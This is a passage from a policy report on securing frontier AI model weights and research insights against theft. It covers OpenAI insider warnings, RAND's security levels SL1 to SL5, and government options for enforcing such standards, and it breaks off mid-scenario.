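In its reply, OpenAI promised to keep devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The company also said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Altman added that OpenAI was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model.

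Senator Chuck Grassley followed up on the SEC complaint on 1 August, asking for the revised employment agreements, the number of employees who had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). He did not ask about theft. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, citing the Times' June report on the insiders. These letters were requests for information, so the security questions in them belong at step 1 of the scale.

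OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, a seat on it and on the board. The article that revealed the breach already mentioned both decisions, so its publicity cannot have caused them, although earlier complaints from staff may have contributed. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Nakasone's appointment gave the board an experienced adviser, but outsiders could not tell from it whether engineers could still reach the weights.

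Knight also defended hiring from abroad, saying that OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks. Federal and California laws limited some kinds of screening because they forbid the company to reject people for their nationality.

### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four witnesses who had worked at or helped govern large AI companies. One of them, William Saunders, had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control AI systems, and had resigned in February. Saunders (2024) said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there had been "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

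Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen a model. He did not describe the flaws, date them or say how long the "long periods" lasted, and his first-hand knowledge ended when he left. His account also concerns a different danger from the 2023 hacker, an outsider who did not reach the models.

The number of engineers makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person able to take the weights has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, perhaps because a foreign agency bribes or threatens them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does it is:

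chance = 1 − 0.999^*n*

This comes to about 3% for 30 people and about 26% for 300. Nobody knows the true probability for one engineer, but reducing the number of people with access helps whatever that probability is.

Under questioning from senators, Saunders said he thought the flaws had lasted because one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down (transcript in Hendrix, 2024). He also said that developers of very dangerous models would first have to "nail security", so that nobody could steal a model before its developer knew what it could do. He feared that if a foreign government stole one, it and the United States might end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use the model.

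He asked Congress for a clear point of contact and legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after a model's release, transparency requirements and an independent oversight organisation. These requests did not follow directly from the warnings. The other witnesses also concentrated on broader rules, and *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) contained the longest list of requests.

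| Witness | Background | Main requests | Nearest point to lab security |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI technical staff | Whistleblower contact and protection, outside testing, transparency, independent oversight | Said that developers must secure dangerous models before they know what the models can do |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI board, 2021 to 2023 | Transparency, research funding, independent audits, whistleblower protection, government expertise, clearer liability | Wanted developers to disclose their risk management and real-world incidents |
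| David Evan Harris | Facebook and Meta | Licensing, liability, ways to tell when AI made something | Opposed exemptions for models with published weights, because nobody can take the weights back |
| Margaret Mitchell | Microsoft and Google, then Hugging Face | Research funding, documentation and disclosure, checks before development, whistleblower support | Listed security among the goals that government might make developers demonstrate |

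Mitchell came closest to proposing a security requirement, but she mentioned it in passing as one of several possible goals. Toner suggested that a federal authority could license auditors to check companies' claims in confidence. Her proposal could reach step 6 of the scale if Congress told the auditors to examine how companies protect their weights, but she did not ask for this in 2024.

The hearing's subject may explain part of the gap. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, were promoting a framework built on licensing, independent oversight and liability, and several witnesses endorsed parts of it. Toner's 2026 testimony dealt with threats to AI companies' intellectual property, but she had first prepared it for a House hearing on trade secrets. The change of topic is therefore weak evidence that her priorities had changed.

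### What other evidence supports

The insiders' best-supported claim is the one about restrictive agreements, because OpenAI promised not to enforce them. The company also confirmed that Aschenbrenner had raised security concerns. The account of the 2023 breach relies on two anonymous people, although it fits an allusion Aschenbrenner had made to the incident on the podcast. Fortune (2024) and the five senators repeated the Times' account, so they do not independently confirm it.

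Saunders's claim about GPT-4 has only indirect support. His former manager, Jan Leike, wrote when he left OpenAI that the company should spend much more of its effort on security and other problems. This suggests that senior staff shared the worry, but Leike did not describe any flaw that would have let engineers take a model. The 2023 breach does not confirm the claim either, since OpenAI could have protected its model weights well even though its messaging system was breached.

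Grievance could have motivated the warnings, particularly Aschenbrenner's, since he published his essays after OpenAI fired him. But he had written the memo while he still worked there, and Saunders resigned and then testified under oath, when a deliberate lie could have had legal consequences. Hawley told the witnesses that they did not have "quite the vested interest" of the executives who had testified earlier.

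Both men had strong beliefs about the stakes. Saunders told the senators that he saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within about three years. Someone who believes this will consider a security flaw more urgent than a skeptical colleague would, even if they agree completely about the flaw itself. The two men's descriptions of what they saw at OpenAI therefore deserve more weight than their judgments about how much protection was enough.

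Their knowledge is also old, because Saunders left in February 2024 and Aschenbrenner in April. OpenAI may since have fixed the flaws they knew about or created new ones. Jacob Coxon's 2026 warning was more recent, but he did not describe a weakness that investigators could look for.

Saunders's claim is easier to check than most, at least for someone with access to OpenAI's records. An investigator could ask for reports of access-control flaws from his three years at the company, compare the dates when staff reported and fixed each flaw, and count the accounts that could have exploited it. The logs might also show whether anyone did. The company could provide all this in confidence. Congress has the power to demand such records, but the senators who wrote to the company in 2024 relied on voluntary answers.

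### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Grassley responded to the witnesses' common request for whistleblower protection by introducing the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill had Republican and Democratic cosponsors, including Hawley and Schatz. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu planned to lead a companion bill in the House, according to MeriTalk.

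The bill would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting "AI security vulnerabilities" or "AI violations". Toner had explained at the hearing that the law needed to cover more than crimes because existing protections mostly apply to illegal conduct, and many worrying practices at AI companies break no law. For example, an engineer might find a hole in the controls around a model's weights that doesn't violate any law. The U.S. Senate text appears to cover an engineer who reports this, because it lists security vulnerabilities separately from violations.

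Under the bill, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would not require a company to fix a reported flaw or the government to investigate it. This makes the bill hard to place on the scale of commitment, although it could give regulators the information they need to enforce a security standard.

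Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act have mostly based their case on the restrictive agreements. Senator Grassley's office said in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such agreements discourage current and former employees from going to the government. The announcement also publicised a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee.

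Grassley's bill went to Cassidy's committee the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's page, last updated in June 2026, listed no later action. California adopted its own whistleblower rules in 2025. The federal bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

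## Defining how much protection to ask for

William Saunders told senators that developers had to "nail security" before they built very dangerous models, but he did not explain how a developer or regulator would know when that had happened. The usual reference for this is RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which lists the ways a thief could reach the weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and sets out what a developer would need to stop each class of attacker. Advocates can now ask for one of the report's security levels, such as SL3 or SL5, instead of "better security".

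### How RAND built the levels

The researchers first defined classes of attackers by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation, so the same intelligence agency can fall into different classes depending on how much it wants a target. They estimated that the most capable countries can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

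Next the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it arrives, armed break-ins and military takeover. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

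The published cases come mostly from outside AI. Hackers got into the retailer Target's network through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. The people behind Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly set up front companies to get one mechanic with a USB drive into the Natanz plant. In AI, RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

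The researchers then asked the experts how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it moves the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The experts commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops.

The researchers put the defence against a vector into the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that worries about criminals but not states can ignore them. The researchers then adjusted the resulting lists with the experts, partly because a developer needs backup defences in case some fail. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

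| Level | Whom it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, access only for staff who need it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
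| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A restricted interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, rehearsed thefts |
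| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

A government could combine any security level with any step on the scale of commitment. For example, a legislature could require SL2 (step 5), or an agency could recommend SL5 in voluntary guidance (step 2).

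The lower levels have better support than the higher ones. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about what it takes to stop a state. Of the 32 interviewees, 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, but only six were government security specialists and only two were specialists in insider threats. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

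The scores may also be too low. RAND points out that attackers probably know methods that defenders do not. A state can cheaply reuse tools it has already built, so the cost of an attack from scratch is a misleading measure. The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. The classes include a count of skilled people, and an attacker with AI agents that can break into computer systems may need fewer of them.

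### How the levels would stop an insider

The example of an engineer who works with a model every day and decides to sell its weights shows what the levels add. At SL1, the company gives access only to people who need it and logs their access. The engineer needs access, so these measures won't prevent the theft, though the log may help investigators afterwards.

At SL2 the weights stay on servers, and the company records every sensitive interaction and watches for copies on its network. The engineer now has to get a very large file past that monitoring. But SL2 is not designed to stop disloyal employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at this level.

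At SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also monitors for unusual behaviour, plants decoys that set off an alarm, and hires an elite outside team to simulate an insider attack. It also cuts the number of people with access. Some experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If Saunders was right that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4, far more people at OpenAI had access than the stricter experts wanted.

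At SL4, the company stops trusting software for its most important defences and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights / permitted rate

Two terabytes would take about five and a half hours to send out at 100 megabytes a second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. However, a system serving millions of customers has to send out a lot of text, so its limit cannot be very low. That may be why the experts disagreed so sharply about the measure, which some considered extremely useful and nearly free and others thought ineffective and very harmful to normal use. SL4 also bans personal devices near the machines and adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip.

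At SL5, a company moves the weights to a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Someone supervises everyone who enters the room, and the rules on moving data should prevent even approved staff from taking much of it out. The company also protects key employees, since a foreign agency might threaten someone it could not bribe.

The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that all *k* of them failed would be:

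chance = 0.3^*k*

This is 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. The calculation depends on the layers failing independently, which is hardest to ensure against insiders. An administrator who helped build the security system might be able to get through several layers at once.

### The SL3 specification

RAND wrote in 2024 that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an official who wanted to put SL3 into a contract had no precise text to use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, provides 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. The researchers adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a security catalogue from the US standards agency NIST.

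A control in that catalogue is a general requirement with blanks to fill in. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation chooses which actions. Anyone who adapts the catalogue for AI has to fill in these blanks, and much of the security depends on how they do it. Dual authorisation would hinder the disloyal engineer if it applied to any copying of the weights, but not if it applied only to changes in the payroll system.

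RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months, though a company with old systems or many sites may take longer. That period is still short enough for a contract or law to set a realistic deadline.

SL3 is designed to protect against criminals and insiders, so it would not satisfy people whose main concern is China. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* nevertheless called it appropriate for the models of the time, on the grounds that criminals might steal weights and publish them for anyone to use. SL3 should also make some state operations harder, since an agency may well try to recruit an insider.

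### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working on SL5, the top of the scale. It brings together about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs, government experts and data centre operators, and released its first draft in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is mainly meant for a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more of its money from using its best models internally and less from selling access to them, so it could afford to cut them off from the internet.

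The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It reproduces the controls and adds instructions for SL5. High-security organisations already use the catalogue, and the overlay shows them only what they would have to change. For dual authorisation, the draft adds a requirement that at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group take part in any operation on the weights.

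The June update of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in 10 families. This is far fewer than the 262 for SL3, but only because the drafters started with the measures that take longest to prepare. To reach SL5, a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The draft puts buildings first because some protections are very hard to add later. It borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form one continuous barrier, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and shielding has to stop radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. A company that has already built an ordinary data centre might have to rebuild much of it.

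Chips take years to design, and a developer can influence the design only before it is finished. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can keep model weights secret even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial threat models left out physical attacks.

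Companies also need time to build a system for vetting staff. The draft sorts employees into five tiers and allows only the top tier into the protected areas without an escort, always with at least two authorised people present. The drafters consider this the closest a private company can get to government security clearances. They don't know whether it is close enough, and say developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

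They are also unsure about their rule for moving weights. Each set of machines with direct access to protected weights would have to sit in one building, and any large transfer to another would have to travel on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculatively suggest carrying updates between the sites once a day. They would drop the disk requirement if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links are safe from state attackers, but nobody has settled that question.

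The draft has a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities. A law that copied this would reach step 5 of the scale, and the legislature would have to add an outside inspector to reach step 6. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce their security standards. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argued that market forces alone would not solve the problem.

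### Why insights are harder to protect

A thief who cannot get the weights may try to steal the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes of attacker and defined a second set of levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting these algorithmic insights. They expect a developer to protect its weights first, since the weights can reveal some of the insights. The developer might then choose a different target for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. They listed 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights, such as drawing a researcher into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

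Several of the best defences for weights do not work for ideas. A company can keep weights off laptops, which rules out whole groups of attacks, but it cannot stop the people who use an idea from knowing it. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, since someone can send a page of notes in less than a second even at 10 kilobytes a second.

Deciding what to protect is also harder for ideas than for weights. Everyone can identify the file that holds the weights. With an idea, someone has to judge how much it improves a model, who needs to know it, and how soon a competitor would discover it anyway. The same method may exist in several forms at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to match controls to types of insight. They let each company decide which of its ideas were sensitive.

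The main defence in the ISLs is to divide knowledge so that no single person has all of it. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of sharing research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments and restricts copying to the clipboard, which might have hindered Linwei Ding. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on protected insights is no longer allowed, and the measures include on-site living quarters. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules interfere with research more directly than securing a server does.

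The evidence for the ISLs is thinner. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They judged only whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted their answers into a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean only that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential.

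### Objections to the higher levels

Many researchers dislike the higher levels because of the delay they would cause. In both of RAND's expert consultations, the measures that most reduced productivity were among the most controversial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noticed that people who stressed the lost productivity did not generally deny the need for security, nor did those who stressed security generally deny the loss. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, which depends on how valuable the asset is and who wants to steal it. Measuring the lost productivity would help, but RAND did not quantify it.

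The SL5 drafters proposed a way to protect the weights with less disruption to everyday research. They would ban live coding on the machines with direct access to the weights and require tests and a digital signature for every program there. On the rest of the isolated network, researchers and AI models could still run experiments that no human had fully reviewed. However, this would leave more of the new ideas exposed to insiders.

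Like Leopold Aschenbrenner, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* identified a problem for a lab that slows down alone, and it advised even a safety-focused developer against adopting SL5 unilaterally. A legal requirement would solve this only among the developers it covers, so an American law would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.

Other critics doubt that any company could keep out a determined superpower. RAND partly concedes this by defining systems at the first four levels as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies, which have also suffered serious breaches. The researchers' interviewees ranged from people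 who thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone to people who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Partial protection would still be useful. If a country can mount 100 standard operations a year and only a handful of top-priority ones, it would have to use one of the handful against a developer at SL4. This would protect most models most of the time. It would do less for a model that can automate AI research, the kind safety advocates worry about most, because a state would probably make that model its top priority.

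Security specialists also worry about checklists. RAND described a trade-off in which a company can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a detailed framework can distract it from its actual weaknesses. The 262 controls for SL3 make this more of a concern because an auditor can count them. A developer could implement nearly all of them and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server, since a thief needs only one route.

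A government could reduce this risk by testing whether a company's security works, in addition to checking that it has the listed controls. The 2024 measures already include some tests of this kind. At SL3, the company hires skilled teams to attack it, and at SL4, testers try to steal the weights by hand and with automated tools. A successful theft would show that the checklist had missed something, but a failed attempt would not prove that the weights were safe, because a state might know methods that the testers did not.

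### Where developers stand

Public estimates of developers' security come from individual judgments, not audits. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said companies do not state their level publicly. The speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at about SL3 in 2026. Anthropic has made a similar claim for itself, describing its models as well protected against organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams.

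These estimates agree fairly well, but they may all draw on the same rumours and company statements. They are also hard to reconcile with the SL3 specification, since a developer that already met SL3 would not need six to 12 months to reach it. Developers may have most of the measures but lack some of the hard ones.

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 suggests that contractors' access might be one gap. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day it launched, although the company was releasing the model only to selected users. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But RAND lists vendors with access to a company's information as an attack vector, and SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer itself.

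## Choosing a policy instrument

A government that wants developers to reach SL3 or SL5 could pass a law requiring it, make security a condition of federal contracts, leave the job to the industry, or help the companies that ask for help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares these four options. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, instead wants the government to develop ways now to protect models from the most capable states, and to decide later whether to make them mandatory.

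### How RAND studied the options

Mitch and colleagues studied how other American industries enforce security standards. They say they reviewed seven regimes, but their methods chapter lists eight: nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two kinds of government contractor. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for the study, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

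Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for companies that fall short. When one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. But there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so the researchers could not tell which regime protects best, and their ratings of the four options for AI are reasoned guesses.

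The evidence is better on whether companies can be trusted to assess their own security. The Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment. Health regulators found similar problems when they started auditing hospitals and insurers instead of relying on self-assessments.

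### Lessons from nuclear and chemical plants

A successful attack on a nuclear or chemical plant, like one on an AI developer, could do most of its harm to people outside the company. The owner therefore has too little reason to pay for protection.

A company cannot run a nuclear reactor without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. Operators have to report incidents and performance figures, which help the commission decide where to send its inspectors. The commission also publishes its penalties, asks for comments on proposed rules, and estimates the costs and benefits of changes that would affect operators. These steps make the rules easier for the industry to accept, and the licence requirement prevents companies from opting out.

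The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) had a more troubled history. According to CISA's *CFATS Rulemaking*, the rules date from 2007 and applied to any site with at least a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. Each site had to report to the Department of Homeland Security, and those the department judged dangerous had to meet 18 security objectives by methods they chose. A university laboratory, for example, could control access to one building instead of fencing the whole campus.

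The programme cost much less than the government had expected. In a Federal Register notice (2020), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, estimated that actual costs were 83% lower than the 2007 forecast. A mailing-list post by Ralph (2020) quotes a revised ten-year figure of $1.68 billion, down from $9.84 billion. Officials had overestimated both the number of sites covered and the price of the security measures. The first mistake is unlikely to recur with frontier AI, since there are few developers and officials know who they are. The chemical figures are also little help in estimating how much security measures would slow research, which is what AI developers worry about most.

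These federal rules had some free-market support. In *R Sheet on Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a paper for the R Street Institute, Dieterle and Zaiac argued that federal regulation was appropriate because chemical companies would suffer only part of the harm an attack did to the country. The programme's legal authority nevertheless expired in 2023, and CISA can no longer enforce the standards. The department had also gone more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance, which some sites no longer found relevant. AI security guidance would probably become outdated much sooner.

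Sites could also escape the stricter rules by reporting incorrect information. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that officials had collected data from about 37,000 facilities and classed about 2,900 as high-risk. They relied on unverified figures to assess the danger of a toxic release. More than 2,700 of 6,400 facilities with chemicals that posed this danger had misreported how far the harm could spread, according to GAO's *Chemical Security 20 Years After the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015). One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a distance of less than a mile, when the correct distance was nearly three times as long. Such an error can put a dangerous site in too low a category whether or not it is deliberate.

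The department later introduced checks on the facilities' figures, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). Tips from the public and staff had been a poor substitute for such checks. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* review of the reporting system found that officials closed 97 of 105 whistleblower reports because the reports did not involve the programme's requirements.

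Checking security plans also took years. The Congressional Research Service (2014) counted 900 approved site plans seven years after the rules came out. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, but it would need inspectors who understood frontier AI systems.

### RAND's four models

In the strictest of RAND's models, Congress passes a law that turns CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST (called CAISSI since autumn 2026), into a regulator. The law sorts developers into three tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^26 operations, a developer must write a plan for resisting state attackers and admit inspectors and government hackers. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it must meet a list of basic controls and pass a yearly audit. Below 10^23, it must register its models and certify its own compliance. All developers must report serious incidents within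 72 hours. Such a law would reach step 6 of the scale of commitment.

The tiers have two weaknesses. Developers would report their own training figures, so the regulator could repeat the mistake of the chemical programme unless it checked them. The thresholds would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and fall into the middle tier, so the regulator's board would have to keep lowering the thresholds. Mitch and colleagues give this regulatory model the highest rating for security, but they expect its standards to match SL3 and SL4, so it might not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

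A second model makes security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies (step 4). The White House budget office could start it with a memo, and the office that already approves cloud services for agencies would run it. An accredited assessor chosen by the developer would test the developer's security. The required level would depend on the work, with up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for top-secret intelligence. This would close a gap in the current system, which lets agencies use several frontier models through approved cloud services without requiring the developers' own systems to meet the full cloud standards. But if nobody can yet achieve SL5, as RAND said in 2024, no developer could qualify for the most sensitive work.

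Developers could instead set up a consortium that writes standards, sends in outside auditors and publishes a list of certified members. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its decisions. The government would have only non-voting representatives, so this model would involve almost no government commitment. Its main advantage is that engineers who know the systems would write the rules, and companies may take their own rules more seriously.

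The history of the electricity grid suggests a consortium might need legal backing. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people, the industry created a body to run voluntary reliability standards. Some utilities did not fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. AI developers might similarly accept binding rules only after a serious theft.

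RAND's fourth model leaves developers to regulate themselves and offers them government help, which is step 2 at most. NIST would write technical standards, including for measures that existing standards do not cover, such as limits on outgoing data. Intelligence agencies would share warnings about attackers. Government hackers would test companies' defences, and may do so more thoroughly than commercial testers. One CISA team spent eight months attacking a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But CISA lost some of these testers to cuts in early 2025.

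The government could also vet employees in sensitive jobs. Requiring a full security clearance would exclude foreign researchers, but officials could instead check names against intelligence databases and tell the company only whether each person passed. The chemical programme ran similar checks and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to facilities.

Developers already partly regulate themselves, and METR counted 12 with published safety policies. Nevo thinks such promises are too weak, noting that Google DeepMind's policy called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do. Government help could improve the standards,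 but most of the incentives would still come from the market, and the evidence would come from the companies themselves.

### Nevo's sprint to SL5

Nevo's proposal, which IFP published in a collection of ambitious projects for AI, would have the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years. The work falls into five areas:

- **Software:** Government specialists would help developers find weaknesses in their code, which can run to billions of lines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on replacing insecure components and on mathematical proofs that programs behave correctly.
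- **Hardware:** Agencies would fund tamper-resistant AI chips, release some protective technology that the government has kept to itself, and trace components back to their manufacturers.
- **Personnel:** CISA and the agency that handles security clearances would design screening for staff with sensitive access. Employees who received threats would have a clear way to get help.
- **Facilities:** After a feasibility study, the government would build small secure sites that can run models but not train them, and then full-scale SL5 data centres.
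- **Security operations:** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using hacking, physical intrusion and borrowed employee credentials. Intelligence agencies would also collect and share more information about threats to AI.

Taxpayers would bear much of the cost. Nevo estimates that the full-scale data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo does not give a total budget or a completion date for the data centres, or say how government and industry would split the costs.

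Nevo proposes building the capacity for SL5 instead of mandating it, because secure chips and buildings take years to develop, while a dangerous new capability might appear suddenly. If the tools already exist, the government can require them when they become necessary. Until then they need not slow anyone down, which answers the objection that SL5 would hold back American research for the sake of a threat that may not materialise. The small secure sites could also be used in an emergency to protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

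The plan does not solve the problem of competition, which Nevo also raises. Even after the government had built the tools, a company that was alone in paying for strong security would fall behind its competitors, so many developers might not use the tools. Part of the plan also looks like a mandate, since companies would have to fix the problems found in the quarterly attacks. Nevo does not explain what law would make a private company let the attackers in or fix what they found.

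### Comparing the instruments

Mitch and colleagues rate their models mainly on security, likely compliance and burden. The table below covers more specific questions, and some of the answers are inferences from the older regimes.

| Instrument | Speed | Developers that sell nothing to government | Burden on small firms | Ability to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a regulator | Slow, because it needs Congress, detailed rules and inspectors | Covered | Light for small models, heavy for large ones | Strong, with inspections and government attack tests |
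| Authorisation for federal use | Faster, because purchasing rules already exist | Not covered | Heavy for firms that want sensitive contracts, none for others | Good for participants, with outside assessors |
| Industry certification | Uncertain, because no large enough body exists | Covered if they join | Avoidable, but large members could write rules that suit themselves | Fair, with outside audits of members |
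| Self-regulation with government help | Fast for warnings and tests, slower for new standards | Can accept or refuse help | Very light | Weak, because companies need not show anything |
| SL5 sprint | Two to three years, longer for the full data centres | Can use the tools or ignore them | Light unless a mandate follows | Strong if companies admit the government's testers |

The choice depends partly on how dangerous officials think a theft would be. Mitch and colleagues consider a strict law more justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter options more suitable if the risks are moderate. But CSET warned that comprehensive legislation may be years away and recommended cheap, light measures in the meantime. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign in 2026 that the government would force companies to act. Officials could start with information-sharing and contract conditions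 while Congress considers a law, but these measures might give Congress an excuse to wait.

Any strict standard could be hard for small firms to meet. Many companies with fewer than 50 employees say the existing security rules for defence and classified work make it hard for them to enter federal contracting. A small AI developer might face the same problem, although a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is unlikely to be short of money.

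### If one developer refuses to meet SL3

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and a model in the top tier. It refuses to require a second person's approval for copying the weights, the sort of control SL3 calls for, because its researchers find this too slow.

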